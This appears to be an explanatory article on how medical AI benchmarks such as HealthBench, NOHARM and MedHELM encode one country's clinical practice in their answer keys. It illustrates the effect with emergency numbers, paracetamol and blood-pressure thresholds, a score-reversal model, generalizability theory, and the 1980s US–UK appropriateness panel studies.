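# Regional bias in medical AI benchmarks whose answers were set by clinicians from one health system

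## How a medical benchmark decides what counts as correct

A medical AI benchmark is regionally biased when its scoring treats the practice of one country, or one group of hospitals, as correct everywhere. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, which developers, researchers and hospitals use to compare AI models. Every benchmark needs an answer key that defines what counts as correct. The key may be one option out of four, a reference answer, or a list of things a good reply should contain. Doctors write or approve many of these keys, and each works in a health system with its own institutions, funding, drug supply, rules and referral routes.

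A person with chest pain who may be having a heart attack should call an ambulance, and the number is 911 in the United States and 119 in Japan. An answer key that requires 911 would mark a model wrong for correctly telling a patient in Osaka to dial 119. Real benchmarks contain items like this. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025), a review of OpenAI's HealthBench benchmark for use in Japan, gives the example of a criterion that requires a US or Russian hotline number in reply to a user with suicidal thoughts, though neither number would help someone in Japan.

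An item is region-dependent if its correct answer differs between countries or health systems. A false penalty occurs when a reply loses points on such an item even though it is appropriate where the patient lives.

### Examinations, panels and guidelines

Examinations are the oldest source of answer keys. MedQA collects questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, and MedMCQA uses Indian entrance examinations. Scoring is easy because it only requires checking whether the model picked the keyed option. Each key is also tied to one country, because a licensing board decides who may practise in its own jurisdiction and has no reason to ask whether the answer holds abroad. These tests have lost much of their use for ranking models. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) already put accuracy on MedQA at about 99%. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that screened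 388 candidate benchmarks for a public index, dropped three tests of medical knowledge because models' scores had bunched near the top.

Medical benchmarks now use open-ended cases, and somebody has to decide what a good reply to each one contains. This is usually a reviewing panel, made up of the clinicians who write, check or approve the answer key. The panel often produces a rubric, which lists the criteria for one case and the points a reply gains or loses for each. A panel can cover situations that no examination or document covers, but the clinicians' reasons go unrecorded. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for this, arguing that people wrote and weighted each criterion "without a transparent rationale" and with no formal link to medical evidence.

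*GAPS* instead generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines, which are recommendations that professional or government bodies publish for managing a condition. Anyone can look up the recommendation behind a criterion, but an answer key built this way is no less regional. Even a deliberately international collection of guidelines reflects medical practice in the countries that publish most. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) describes CPGBench, a benchmark built from 4,792 guidelines from health departments, hospitals and medical societies. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany supply large numbers of its recommendations, while Japan, Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China supply relatively few.

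Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, also point out that guidelines set generic professional standards, take years to write and are not binding, so a doctor can depart from one and still be right. They find the same weakness in drug labels, which some benchmark builders use as a source of answers. A label from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) limits what a manufacturer may advertise, and it leaves out off-label prescribing, which accounts for 30 to 80% of medication use in some fields. Kaul and Khurshid wrote a test question from a published case in which the drug ivacaftor resolved a patient's pancreatitis. The wrong answer, "ineffective", passed both automated checks that one label-based benchmark uses to verify its answer key. Kaul and Khurshid are concerned with accuracy in general, but relying on FDA labels also has a regional consequence,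 because other regulators approve drugs for their own lists of uses.

In practice, benchmarks combine clinicians' experience with guidelines. A clinician drafts an ideal answer, someone splits it into criteria, and a relevant guideline, where one exists, is cited beside each criterion.

### HealthBench, from conversation to score

OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, in May 2025. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, nearly ten for each conversation.

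Each conversation stops at a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. A grader then goes through the rubric for that conversation and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the reply meets it. A grader can be a person, but here it is another model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to TechRound's *What Is OpenAI HealthBench*. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe things a good reply does, and negative ones describe mistakes. The score of a case is the points for all the criteria met, divided by the most a reply could earn:

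$$s=\frac{\sum_i m_i\,p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if not. Criteria with negative points count only in the numerator.

Suppose a user in Osaka, writing in English, describes crushing chest pain, and an American doctor has written the rubric. The case is invented, as are the three replies:

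| Criterion | Points | Reply A: "call 911", take aspirin | Reply B: "call 119", take aspirin | Reply C: as A, but wait an hour first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call 911 | +10 | met | not met | met |
| Advises aspirin unless the user is allergic | +6 | met | met | met |
| Warns against driving to hospital | +4 | not met | not met | not met |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | not met | not met | met |
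| **Score** | | 16/20 = 0.80 | 6/20 = 0.30 | 8/20 = 0.40 |

Reply B is the only one that gives the right emergency number for Osaka, but it ranks last, below a reply that could kill the patient. If the doctor had written "tells the user to call the local emergency number", B would have scored 0.80 and A would have dropped to 0.30.

The benchmark score is the average over all cases, clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so one bad criterion among 5,000 cases barely affects it. But if such criteria lowered a model's score by 0.5 in one case in twenty, its average would fall by 0.025, or 2.5 points on a scale of 100. That is more than some of the gaps between leading models on HealthBench's successor, where GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were 1.1 points apart at launch. The ranking would change only if some models localised their advice more than others, because equal localisation would lower all their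 scores by the same amount.

The grader is a separate source of error. Ismail and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that the model grader did better than the average physician in five of seven themes, with a macro-F1 of 0.709 (a measure of agreement on which random guessing gets 0.50). This figure measures how well the grader applies a criterion, not whether the criterion suits the patient's country. A grader that applied every criterion correctly would still give Reply B 0.30.

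### Who sits on the panels

Using "physicians who had practised in 60 countries" must be some safeguard against regional bias, but its effect on the answer key depends on how many doctors each country contributed and how many rubrics they wrote. The 262 physicians could include one from each of 59 countries and 203 from the sixtieth, or four or five from each country. The past tense also matters, because a doctor who trained in Lagos and has worked in Houston for twenty years adds Nigeria to the list while writing rubrics from an American clinic. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) misses this distinction and describes the 262 as "practicing across 60 countries".

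*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, April 2026) covers three kinds of work that clinicians bring to a chatbot: consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations using ChatGPT for Clinicians, and three or more physicians then wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. The team kept 525 of 15,079 candidates, and cases that were hard for OpenAI's own models were about 3.5 times as common in that selection as in the full pool. In about a third of the cases, physicians were deliberately trying to make the model fail. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) reports that the physicians span 50 countries and 26 specialties, but a count of countries again doesn't show how many physicians came from each. ChatGPT for Clinicians opened only to verified clinicians in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI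 says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*.

The scoring formula is the same, except that it deducts points for length. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report a deduction of about 0.00003 for each character beyond 2,000. A reply already over 2,000 characters that adds 500 more on how the advice differs between countries therefore loses about 1.5 points out of 100, unless the rubric has a criterion that rewards the addition. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also found that the same replies from their own system scored 0.627 with GPT-5.4 as grader and 0.659 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

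Hicks and colleagues also asked physicians to answer all the cases, matched by specialty, with web access and no time limit. The physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, against 59.0 for the best AI system. This may be partly because rubrics reward completeness and working doctors are brief. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, asked experts to write reference answers, which averaged 94 words, while typical model replies run to 200 to 500. Doctors can therefore lose many points for reasons unrelated to geography, so a low score for a foreign doctor or a foreign-style answer is weak evidence of regional bias until someone checks which criteria the answer missed.

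Other panels come entirely or mostly from a single institution. MedHELM is a suite of 35 benchmarks, and 26 of the 29 clinicians who helped to validate it worked at Stanford. The clinicians sorted types of medical work into categories and judged whether the list of tasks was complete, but they did not set the answers. Seventeen of the 35 benchmarks already existed and had their own answer keys. Stanford's influence is more direct in the new private datasets that Bedi and colleagues made with its hospital system, mainly for administrative work. One covers referrals to a single named clinic. For open-ended tasks, three models grade each reply partly on "adherence to medical guidelines", and the definition does not specify which country's guidelines apply.

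In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) began with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice, and reduced them to 100 cases in ten specialties. Twenty-nine board-certified physicians, three to a case, set the answers by rating 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a nine-point scale. If a model leaves out an action rated 7 or above, that counts as a harm of omission, and if it recommends one rated 3 or below, that counts as a harm of commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 carry no harm either way.

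Wu and colleagues tried to limit the influence of local habit by assigning reviewers from different institutions. In 61% of cases, the reviewers made small changes, adding missing details or acceptable alternatives so that the advice would apply beyond one hospital. Raters could mark two options as equivalent and were told to ignore financial and system-level harm. All three ratings fell within two points of each other for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions.

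All of this deals with differences between hospitals. It does much less about differences between countries if the reviewers work in the same one, and the paper's author list, mostly from Stanford and Boston institutions, suggests that most of them worked in the United States. Doctors who follow the same guidelines will tend to agree partly for that reason. The 95.5% is good evidence that the answer key is reliable in its own setting, but it doesn't show whether a doctor in Nairobi or Seoul would agree with the key. Wu and colleagues note that the ratings came mainly from specialists with the practice patterns of academic medical centres.

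Ismail and colleagues' benchmark has 184 criteria but only five cases, including an overnight digoxin poisoning and a ruptured aortic aneurysm in a hospital without vascular surgeons. Unusually, they say outright that the rubrics "cite predominantly UK/US guidance", from bodies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), and may not transfer to other health systems.

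The table lists these panels alongside CPGBench and two benchmarks that are openly labelled as national. The first, CHI-Bench, tests American healthcare administration and is part of the *InclusionMed* index. The second is the Chinese benchmark that Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *ClinConsensus*.

| Benchmark | Who or what set the key | Where | What the authors report about it |
|---|---|---|---|
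| HealthBench | 262 physicians | Had practised in 60 countries | OpenAI gives the number of countries |
| HealthBench Professional | Three or more physicians per rubric | 50 countries | Hicks and colleagues offer it as a measure of real-world clinical tasks |
| MedHELM | Existing keys, plus new datasets; 29 clinicians checked the task list | 26 of the 29 at Stanford | Bedi and colleagues list the affiliations in an appendix |
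| NOHARM | 29 board-certified physicians | Cases from Stanford; reviewers from several institutions | Wu and colleagues note the tilt towards academic medical centres |
| Five-case study | Clinicians, each in their own specialty | Guidance mostly from the UK and US | Ismail and colleagues warn that it may not transfer |
| CPGBench | 4,792 published guidelines | Several countries and international bodies | *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* breaks recommendations down by country |
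| CHI-Bench | An operations handbook, workflow checks and rubrics | United States | *InclusionMed* describes all 75 cases as American |
| ClinConsensus | 141 physicians | China | Zheng and colleagues present it as grounded in local Chinese practice |

### Local keys, biased keys and two other problems

A benchmark has key bias when its answer key counts one region's practice as correct and nothing indicates that the practice is regional. CHI-Bench and ClinConsensus do not have this bias because each is labeled with its country. A hospital in Germany can see at once that a test of American insurance approvals is not about its own work.

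An average score can hide where its benchmarks came from. The InclusionMed Index averages five benchmarks with equal weight. One is CHI-Bench, and another is a set of 312 diagnostic cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The paper states both origins, but someone who reads only the ranking, which Gemini 4 Argon leads with 49.1, cannot tell that either benchmark is included. The hospital cases are less worrying than CHI-Bench, because a diagnosis probably applies across health systems better than an insurance rule does.

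People often confuse key bias with two other problems that produce similar scores. One is the model default, the country whose practice a model follows when the prompt names none. If a user mentions chest pain but no location and the model answers "call 911", that assumption comes from the model and would be there whichever answer key was used. The other is weakness in a language. A model may misread a symptom or a drug name in Japanese that it would have understood in English, and it should lose points for that error.

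The language of a question does not reliably show which country it comes from. HealthBench's conversations come in 49 languages, but a question in Portuguese may come from Lisbon, where the ambulance number is 112, or from São Paulo, where it is 192. Adapting a benchmark to another health system therefore takes more than translation. It requires localisation, which means rewriting the cases and criteria, as *JHealthBench-L* (2026) does with HealthBench for Japan.

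To tell these three problems apart, a researcher has to change one thing at a time. Marking the same reply against a second country's answer key reveals bias in the key. Adding the patient's country to the prompt reveals the model's default country, and asking the same question in another language, with the country fixed, reveals a language weakness. An ordinary benchmark run changes none of these, and two of the problems can cancel out in the score. For example, a model that defaults to the United States gets full points for telling the patient in Osaka to dial 911 if the answer key is also American but not labelled as such.

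## How reviewers' local practice enters the answer key

Clinicians who write an answer key draw on how they would treat their own patients, which depends partly on where they work. Local practice can enter the key at six stages: choosing the cases, wording the criteria, leaving criteria out, assigning points, judging how serious a mistake is, and settling disputes. *JHealthBench-L* has examples from most of these stages, because its team rewrote 79 HealthBench cases for Japan and recorded why it changed each criterion.

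### From choosing cases to settling disputes

Clinicians tend to write about the kinds of patients they see. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, a review of HealthBench for Japan, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) point to conversations about billing US Medicare and to one about a lung infection in a patient with cystic fibrosis, which is extremely rare in Japan. A Japanese panel would probably not have written either. The choice of cases therefore determines which country's knowledge earns points, even before anyone grades an answer.

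The wording of a criterion can turn general advice into a local rule. In one HealthBench case, a user writing in Brazilian Portuguese describes acute chest pain, and a criterion worth 9 points requires the Brazilian emergency numbers. Those numbers suit a patient in Brazil but would be wrong if the case were reused elsewhere, so the local assumption that a benchmark carries into other countries need not be American. Hisada and colleagues give a milder example about diet in type 2 diabetes. The model recommended fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans), and the grader failed it partly for not naming foods such as cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. The grader also fairly faulted the reply for never saying to eat more protein to feel full.

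Missing criteria are harder to notice than badly worded ones, because a reviewer has to think of them unprompted. Japan has a telephone line, #7119, that advises callers on whether they need an ambulance. An author in São Paulo or Chicago has no reason to write a criterion about it, so a reply that mentions it gets no credit. The *JHealthBench-L* team added only 10 criteria to a set of about 1,000. That may understate what was missing, because the team had told the model that drafted the Japanese version not to add any, so all additions had to come from the physicians.

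A criterion's points reflect how much its author thinks the advice matters, so they also determine how much a response loses when it is penalized wrongly. The Japanese physicians changed the points on 14 criteria. Some changes corrected plain mistakes, such as an 8-point deduction for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions.

To set negative points, physicians must also judge how serious a mistake is. HealthBench has a case about a breastfeeding mother who takes the antidepressant sertraline and feels groggy. Its rubric gives 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose, and deducts 10 for recommending the same thing without telling her to ask her psychiatrist first. *JHealthBench-L* traces the contradiction to the merging of several physicians' rubrics. Nothing indicates that those physicians worked in different countries, so the case shows only how far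 such judgements can vary. Differences between health systems can add to that variation. The chest-pain rubric deducts points if the reply doesn't tell the patient to take aspirin, but a doctor who expects the ambulance crew to give it might not count that as a mistake. In Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark, a single point on the rating scale can separate a harmless omission from a harmful one, so a small national difference in how strongly doctors favour a test could decide whether a model's answer counts as harmful.

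Finally, the person who settles disagreements usually comes from the same health system. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a careful procedure involving fourteen clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Seven wrote the criteria, three checked the evidence, two ruled on disputes and two advised on scope. Clinicians with a direct conflict of interest, which could include ties to an organisation that writes guidelines, took no part in the final ruling. These rules guard against personal and commercial interests, but not against an assumption that all fourteen clinicians share.

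Voting on an international panel can have the same result. If four of five reviewers work in country A and one in country B, country A's answer can win on every region-dependent item, and the key will not record the dissent. Some teams recheck labels only where graders disagree. In the five-case study by Ismail and colleagues, each criterion had one expert label, which the team reconciled where the automated graders differed. If the graders' outputs reflected the expert's regional assumption, no disagreement would prompt the team to review the label.

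### Why sound answers differ

These differences between countries matter mainly because both answers are often defensible. Paracetamol (acetaminophen) overdose is a clear example because the guidance sets a numerical threshold. Doctors measure the drug in the patient's blood and give the antidote, acetylcysteine, if the level four hours after the overdose reaches a treatment line. An early version of the line started at 200 mg/L. According to *Paracetamol as a toxic substance for children*, the FDA insisted on lowering it by 25% for safety, which produced the American line of 150. British doctors used 200 for most patients and 100 for those at higher risk until 2012, when new advice set a single line of 100 for everyone. Northern Ireland's Department of Health circulated that advice in *Paracetamol overdose* (2012). Dutch guidelines imply a line of 75, judging by the patient selection in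 *Paracetamol Half-Life Declines over Time After an Acute Overdose*.

| Level four hours after a single overdose | United States (150 mg/L) | United Kingdom (100 mg/L) | Netherlands (75 mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 mg/L | No antidote | Antidote | Antidote |
| 85 mg/L | No antidote | No antidote | Antidote |

A lower treatment line protects more livers but exposes more people to the antidote's side effects. *Impact of Amending the Acetylcysteine Marketing Authorisation on Treatment of Paracetamol Overdose* explains that these side effects are especially common in patients with low paracetamol levels, which was part of the case for treating fewer people. A committee can use the evidence to estimate how much liver damage and how many side effects each line would lead to, but it has to judge for itself how to weigh one against the other.

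Blood pressure guidelines differ in a similar way. In a European commentary, Kanbay, Copur and colleagues (2026) note that the 2025 American guideline defines hypertension as 130/80 mmHg or above, while the two main European guidelines use 140/90. An otherwise healthy person at 134/84 therefore has hypertension only under the American definition. If changes in diet and exercise fail, the American guideline considers drugs reasonable for this person, while the European ones generally do not. *Shifting Thresholds*, a study of who qualifies for treatment under the American rules, attributes such differences to "health-system philosophy", even where patients' underlying risk is the same.

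Disease frequency also changes the right answer, and it can do so without any disagreement about medicine. Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have an infection (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who do not (its specificity). The chance that a person with a positive result is infected, called the positive predictive value, depends on the prevalence $\pi$, the share of people tested who have the infection:

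$$\text{PPV}=\frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Per 10,000 people tested | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, test positive | 90 | 2,700 |
| Not infected, test positive | 495 | 350 |
| **Positive results that are correct** | **15%** | **89%** |
| Infected, test negative | 10 | 300 |
| Not infected, test negative | 9,405 | 6,650 |

At 1% prevalence, a doctor who sees a positive result should usually order a second test before treating, but at 30%, treating at once may be sensible. If the doctor's rule is to treat when infection is more likely than not, the right answer changes from retesting to treating at a prevalence of about 5.3%. Among people who test negative, about 1 in 940 still have the infection at 1% prevalence, compared with about 1 in 23 at 30%. A question that gives the test result but not the country therefore has no single answer, even though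 it seems to require only arithmetic.

Guidelines rely on calculators that predict how often people like the patient fall ill, and a calculator fitted to one population may be wrong for another. Kanbay and colleagues report that the American blood pressure guideline identifies high-risk patients using equations developed in the United States and a ten-year risk cut-off of 7.5%. The 2024 European guideline uses a different calculator, SCORE2, and a cut-off of 10%.

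The right answer also depends on which drugs and tests are available. A doctor can use a paracetamol treatment line only if a laboratory can measure the blood level in time. Jeong, Cha and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of cut-off values in acute paracetamol overdose following the United Kingdom guidelines*, write that emergency centres in some developing countries cannot get results quickly enough and so base treatment on the dose the patient reports taking. An answer key that rewards waiting for the blood level would penalise good care there. *JHealthBench-L* replaced enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, with an older form of heparin to match Japanese practice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), which draws its answers from the British reference work *BMJ Best Practice*, acknowledges that essential drug lists, available tests and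 disease patterns differ substantially in poorer countries.

Clinicians usually have to weigh cost alongside speed and equipment. *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) describes how cost, radiation, diagnostic value and time to treatment affect the choice of scan in different countries. For a suspected stroke, American protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that the patient can receive a clot-dissolving drug. French and Korean protocols favour an early MRI scan, which reveals more about the cause and the likely outcome. A hospital organised around one scan can't simply switch to the other when a chatbot recommends it.

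The same authors point out that French malpractice law holds doctors to the standard of a reasonable clinician working in France, so advice that is lawful in one country can leave a doctor liable in another. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) used HealthBench to test Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. Some answers lost points for following Indian law or quoting Indian prices, because the rubrics assumed American legal protections and costs in dollars. The paper also found mismatched assumptions about diet, which is a matter of custom, like the tofu and natto in the Japanese example.

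### How the answer key can reverse a ranking

A simple model shows what these differences do to scores. Let $d$ be the share of items that are region-dependent, and $s$ the share of the other items that an AI model gets right. On the region-dependent items, the model gives country A's answer with probability $p$ and country B's with probability $r$. Its scores under the two countries' keys are

$$S_A=(1-d)\,s+d\,p,\qquad S_B=(1-d)\,s+d\,r,$$

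and the difference between them is

$$S_A-S_B=d\,(p-r).$$

Performance on the shared items cancels out. The difference is large only if many items are region-dependent and the model clearly favours one country. The following numbers are invented, with $d=0.2$:

| | Shared items correct ($s$) | Gives A's answer ($p$) | Gives B's answer ($r$) | Score under key A | Score under key B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
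| Model U | 90% | 90% | 10% | **90.0%** | 74.0% |
| Model V | 88% | 30% | 70% | 76.4% | **84.4%** |

Model U scores 13.6 points higher than V under A's key and 10.4 points lower under B's, although the replies are the same. A hospital in country B that chose its model from A's leaderboard would pick the worse one for its patients. A $d$ far below 0.2 would also reverse the ranking, because U leads by only two percentage points on the shared items. Under B's key, V scores higher once $d$ exceeds about 3.2%.

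If half of the region-dependent items in the answer key follow A and half follow B, U scores 82.0% and V scores 80.4%. The average no longer favours either country, but a reply that would be right in one country is still marked wrong on every item that follows the other, so a hospital in A or B can't tell from the score how well the model would serve it.

With open-ended replies, $p$ and $r$ can add up to more than 1, because a reply can give both countries' emergency numbers, or to less than 1, because a reply can be wrong everywhere. Where criteria carry different points, $d$ is better understood as the share of points than of items.

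### Why agreement within one country hides the problem

Benchmark builders often cite agreement among their reviewers as evidence that the answer key is sound. Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, explains why this agreement cannot rule out bias in the key. The theory divides the variation in a set of scores among its possible sources, called facets (Tavakol and Brennan, 2013, *Medical education assessment*). In a practical examination for medical students, the facets might be the examiner, the case and the actor playing the patient.

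A facet can affect the scores without showing up in the analysis. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and illustrates it with an essay test. If every student writes on the same topic, a high mark could mean that the student writes well or that the topic suited them. Adding examiners doesn't help, because they all read essays on that one topic.

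An answer key written in a single country has the same problem, with country in place of essay topic. Suppose doctors rate how appropriate various actions are. Some actions are better than others everywhere, and $\sigma^2_i$ is the variance from this source. Some are better in one country than in another, which adds an item-by-country variance, $\sigma^2_{ic}$. Doctors within a country also disagree among themselves, with variance $\sigma^2_e$. If $n$ doctors from one country rate every action, the reliability that their data show is

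$$R_{\text{within}}=\frac{\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_{ic}}{\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_{ic}+\sigma^2_e/n}.$$

A benchmark for use in many countries needs to know how well the ratings would hold up elsewhere:

$$R_{\text{across}}=\frac{\sigma^2_i}{\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_{ic}+\sigma^2_e/n}.$$

The across-country formula differs only in leaving $\sigma^2_{ic}$ out of the numerator. With data from one country, we can estimate the sum $\sigma^2_i+\sigma^2_{ic}$ but not its two parts. With invented values of 0.5 for $\sigma^2_i$, 0.4 for $\sigma^2_{ic}$ and 0.1 for $\sigma^2_e$, the reliability of one doctor's answers is 0.90 within the country and 0.50 across countries. With ten doctors, reliability rises to 0.99 within the country but only 0.55 across countries, and adding more doctors from the same country cannot raise the across-country figure above 0.56.

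Brennan stresses that larger samples and repeated studies do not remove this kind of confounding. The remedy is a second study, which can be smaller than the first, with at least two conditions of the missing facet. Here, doctors from two or more countries would rate the same items, and the analysis must include country. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), for example, estimates the influence of the individual physician and of the rubric criterion but has no term for country.

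High agreement between reviewers from one country is still useful for a benchmark meant only for that country. Two Japanese physicians reviewed *JHealthBench-L*, which is meant for Japan, and gave the same verdict on 93.7% of its criteria, usually that the criterion needed no change. They also caught five criteria that still contained foreign assumptions. Japanese assumptions would have been harder for them to find, but they did not need to find these in a benchmark for Japan.

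### Where medicine is universal

The American osteoporosis guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator of about ten variables, while the one for German-speaking countries uses a calculator with more than fifty. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) uses these guidelines to reject the view, which many doctors would hold, that good medicine should be the same everywhere because the body works the same way and the research is international. The paper concludes that medicine rarely has a single correct answer. That goes too far, because both guidelines aim to find and treat people at high risk of fractures, and they will presumably agree on many patients.

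Hisada and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash classify HealthBench's conversations and rubrics by whether they would work in Japan. It classified 82.1% of the conversations as directly applicable, but only 39.1% of the rubrics. This suggests that patients' questions carry over better than the standards for answering them. However, no doctor checked the classification, and the counts imply that each case's whole rubric got one verdict, so a single foreign detail could be enough for a rubric to need changes. Zheng and colleagues put the median at 11 criteria per case, so if each affected rubric contained just one regional criterion, about 6% of all criteria would be regional. The true share could be much higher, but even 6% is nearly double the share at which models U and V swapped places.

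The objection holds best for questions about what is happening in the body, such as how a drug works or which diagnosis fits a complete set of findings. If the findings leave room for doubt, the most likely diagnosis also depends on how common each disease is in the region. Some advice also applies everywhere. In Hisada and colleagues' example, a traveller asking about vaccinations should check what the destination requires and see a travel clinic. The objection fails when a good answer has to include a phone number, a treatment threshold, a particular drug or a place to go.

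A question's topic alone doesn't show whether its answer varies by region. "Does a patient with a blood pressure of 134/84 have hypertension?" has different answers in the United States and Europe, but "Should a patient with that reading and established heart disease take medication to lower it?" has the same answer under all three guidelines that Kanbay and colleagues compare. Similarly, American, British and Dutch doctors all treat paracetamol poisoning with acetylcysteine, so a question about the antidote has the same answer in all three countries, but a question about the treatment line does not.

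Some regional differences are also less justified than others. Kanbay and colleagues would like the blood pressure guidelines to converge on common terms and targets, and a local rule may be out of date. A penalty is false only if the reply's advice is appropriate for the patient, and local custom alone does not make it appropriate. An answer key that accepted whatever local doctors usually do would count their poor practices as correct.

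## Doctors from different countries judging the same cases

The most direct way to test whether a doctor's country affects an answer key is to give the same cases to doctors from different health systems. Researchers began doing this in the 1980s because they wanted to measure how many operations were unnecessary and needed doctors to identify them.

### The appropriateness method

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles developed a standard method for such judgements. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes it step by step. Researchers review the evidence on a medical procedure and write a long list of "indications", each describing one type of patient in detail. One indication for heart surgery describes a patient with severe angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries)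 despite the best drug treatment, two diseased arteries, a moderately weakened heart, a very positive stress test and a low to moderate surgical risk.

A panel of experts then rates each indication from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). The experts first rate the list alone at home. Then they meet for a day or two, see how the others voted, discuss the differences and rate everything again, with no pressure to agree. The procedure is classed as appropriate for that type of patient if the median rating is 7 to 9, inappropriate if it is 1 to 3, and uncertain if it falls in between or if the panel remains badly split. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM benchmark uses the same scale and cut-offs.

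Panel members have to ignore cost and imagine an average patient seeing an average physician in an average health care setting. The second instruction leaves room for regional differences, because the average hospital differs between Nottingham and Seattle, and doctors will probably picture the kind they know.

### American and British panels

Brook, Kosecoff and colleagues (1988), in *Diagnosis and Treatment of Coronary Disease*, had an American and a British panel rate the same indications for coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and bypass surgery, which routes blood around blockages. Each panel had nine doctors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Much of Heart Surgery Done in U.S. Deemed Unnecessary*. The researchers then applied both sets of ratings to real patients' records.

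The British panel judged far more of the procedures inappropriate. The bypass patients were 386 people in Washington state on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme mainly for older people. About 50 of their operations were inappropriate by the American ratings, and about 135 by the British ratings. A later study, *Comparison of the appropriateness of coronary angiography and coronary artery bypass graft*, compared Canadian and American criteria in the same way and found much smaller differences.

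| Patients and procedure | Inappropriate by US criteria | Inappropriate by the other country's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Angiography, first group in the US–UK study | 17% | 42% (UK) |
| Angiography, second group in the US–UK study | 27% | 60% (UK) |
| Bypass, Washington state | 13% | 35% (UK) |
| Angiography, Canada | 5% | 9% (Canada) |
| Angiography, New York | 4% | 10% (Canada) |
| Bypass, Canada | 3% | 4% (Canada) |
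| Bypass, New York | 2% | 6% (Canada) |

In the later study, the Canadian criteria were slightly stricter than the American ones for patients from both Canada and New York. Each place had lower rates of inappropriate procedures than the other when judged by its own country's criteria, but the gaps were only one or two percentage points, which samples of this size could produce by chance.

Brook and colleagues also found that the American and British panels ranked the indications in much the same order. The panels differed mainly in how far down that order an indication still counted as appropriate, and this difference can strongly affect benchmark results. Suppose a British panel rated every indication exactly two points lower than an American one. The two sets of ratings would correlate perfectly, but an action that the Americans rated 8 would drop from appropriate to uncertain, and one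 they rated 5 would drop from uncertain to inappropriate. Under NOHARM's scoring, omitting the first action would count as harm only with the American key, and recommending the second would count as harm only with the British key. The reliability formulas from generalizability theory given earlier would also miss this difference, because they measure whether doctors rank actions alike.

The British doctors gave more weight to the patient's symptoms and to how much drug treatment the patient had already received, so disagreement between the panels varied by patient and was presumably greatest for those with mild symptoms or little earlier treatment.

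Both panels were told to ignore cost, so that instruction evidently does not remove national differences. Fitch and colleagues cite testimony by Brook that British doctors performed a seventh as many cardiac procedures as American doctors, often after long waits. Doctors who have spent their careers reserving an operation for the sickest patients may come to see it as unsuitable for the rest. Wu and colleagues similarly told their raters to ignore financial and system-level harm, but the same habits could still affect the ratings.

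Despite scarcity, British practice did not always meet British standards. *The Appropriateness of the Use of Cardiovascular Procedures* (1993) reviewed 320 angiographies and 319 bypass operations from England's Trent region, and a substantial portion were less than appropriate by both countries' criteria. Gray, Hampton and colleagues had judged 21% of angiographies and 16% of bypass operations inappropriate in an earlier audit of the same region, *Audit of coronary angiography and bypass surgery* (1990). An answer key based on what a country's doctors consider appropriate can therefore differ a good deal from one based on what they do.

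### How much of the gap is due to country

Each country had only one panel, so some of the gap between the American and British ratings could come from which eighteen people took part. Fitch and colleagues describe a study that tested this kind of effect by randomly assigning experts to three parallel panels for each of two procedures. The panels agreed well on procedures to restore blood flow to the heart but less than adequately on hysterectomy. Because the US–UK gap also concerned the heart, the first result makes it less likely that chance explains the whole gap.

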